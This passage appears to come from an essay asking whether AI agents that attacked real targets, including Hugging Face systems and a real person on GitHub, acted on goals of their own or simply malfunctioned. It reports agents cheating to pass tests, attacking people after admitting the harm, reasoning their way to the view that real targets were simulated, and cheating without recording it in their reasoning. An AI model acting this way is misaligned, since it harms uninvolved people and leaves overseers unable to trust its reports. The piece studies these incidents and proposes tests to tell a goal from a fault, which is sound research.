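The conditions in 2026 lend this some support. The operators had switched off safeguards, and many of the Hugging Face agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. In the tests it reported in August, AISI also gave the agents open internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions.

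But the input doesn't explain everything. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the record of the GitHub incident, and it began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models, tested under similar conditions, began it in between 0 and 13%. Much of the explanation must therefore lie in Mythos 5 itself. Each model is still a function of its input, though a different one, as a defender of the preprint could reply. But a function from history to probabilities can describe people too, so this doesn't show that the behaviour lacked a goal. The 17% of replays in which Mythos 5 didn't begin the attack don't show that it could choose, since random sampling can produce such variation.

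Calling something a malfunction leaves open whether it has a goal. A guide dog that drags its owner to the butcher's is malfunctioning as a guide dog, but it is trying to get meat. A vending machine that drops two packets of crisps is also malfunctioning, but it has no goal. Behaviour is a malfunction if it differs from what the designers or owners wanted, but whether it is goal-directed depends on why it occurs. The preprint is right that breaking instructions doesn't by itself show intention. Its stronger claim, that an agent in these cases *only* malfunctions, needs evidence that the agent is more like the vending machine than the dog.

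The preprint mentions a test from the philosopher Reto Gubelmann for telling whether a model is malfunctioning or acting on its own intentions. The answer depends on whether its outputs trace back to conditions its creator specified. It is unclear how this applies to the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI's instructions ruled out the agents' methods, so the attack doesn't trace back to the instructions. But it may trace back to OpenAI's training, which rewarded passing scores, even if OpenAI never meant to reward cheating.

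### Evidence for a goal and evidence for a fault

The agents' written accounts of their reasons are weaker evidence than they seem. METR had so much material that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of it. These reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR worries that the reviewers' summaries exaggerate how well the attackers coordinated.

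Mythos 5's stated reasons are also a poor guide. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI replayed the GitHub incident and added information that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model sometimes agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. In other cases it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, and AISI never saw it mistake a simulated target for a real one.

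AISI calls this *motivated reasoning*, a bias towards conclusions that let the model carry on with its task. One-sided mistakes fit that description, but a model that met many simulated targets in training might also assume that the next one is simulated, whether or not the assumption helps it. To separate these explanations, AISI could give the model a task that it can finish only if the target is real. Motivated reasoning should then lead it to mistake simulated targets for real ones.

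The unchanged attack rate doesn't show whether the agent had a goal or was following a fixed routine. Learning that a real person might suffer makes the attack worse, but the protected information is still just as useful for the task. An agent that wanted to finish and gave little weight to harm would therefore continue, and so would an agent following a routine. As with the rats and the pellets, a test that could distinguish the two would change the outcome the agent seems to be after.

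For the Hugging Face agents, that outcome was a pass. An experimenter could rebuild the situation in a sealed simulation and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that nobody checks how they get the answer. If agents attack in order to pass, the half told this should hand in the answer and leave the simulated Hugging Face alone. If that half attacks about as often as the other, some feature of the situation, such as a failed attempt or an exposed password, is probably triggering the attack whether or not it is useful. Something close to this test happened when the attack yielded little about the scorer and activity against Hugging Face dropped. But many agents' runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced the activity anyway.

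Training records could help too. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour traces back to particular training runs, and whether an agent would have gone further in different circumstances. If training had rewarded one kind of cheating and the agents used only that kind, even where it couldn't work, that would suggest a learned routine. If they switched to a method they had never used before, once they had reason to think it would work better, that would suggest a goal. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in its reasoning. One would expect that of a habit, but a model may not write down everything that influences it.

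To show that an agent had a goal nobody gave it, an experimenter would have to look at what the agent does after it has passed its task. The clerk who reads the salary list keeps reading after she has the key. If an agent had submitted its answer, knew it had passed and still kept searching Hugging Face, its task would no longer explain the search. The experimenter would also have to make sure no other agent was asking it to continue.
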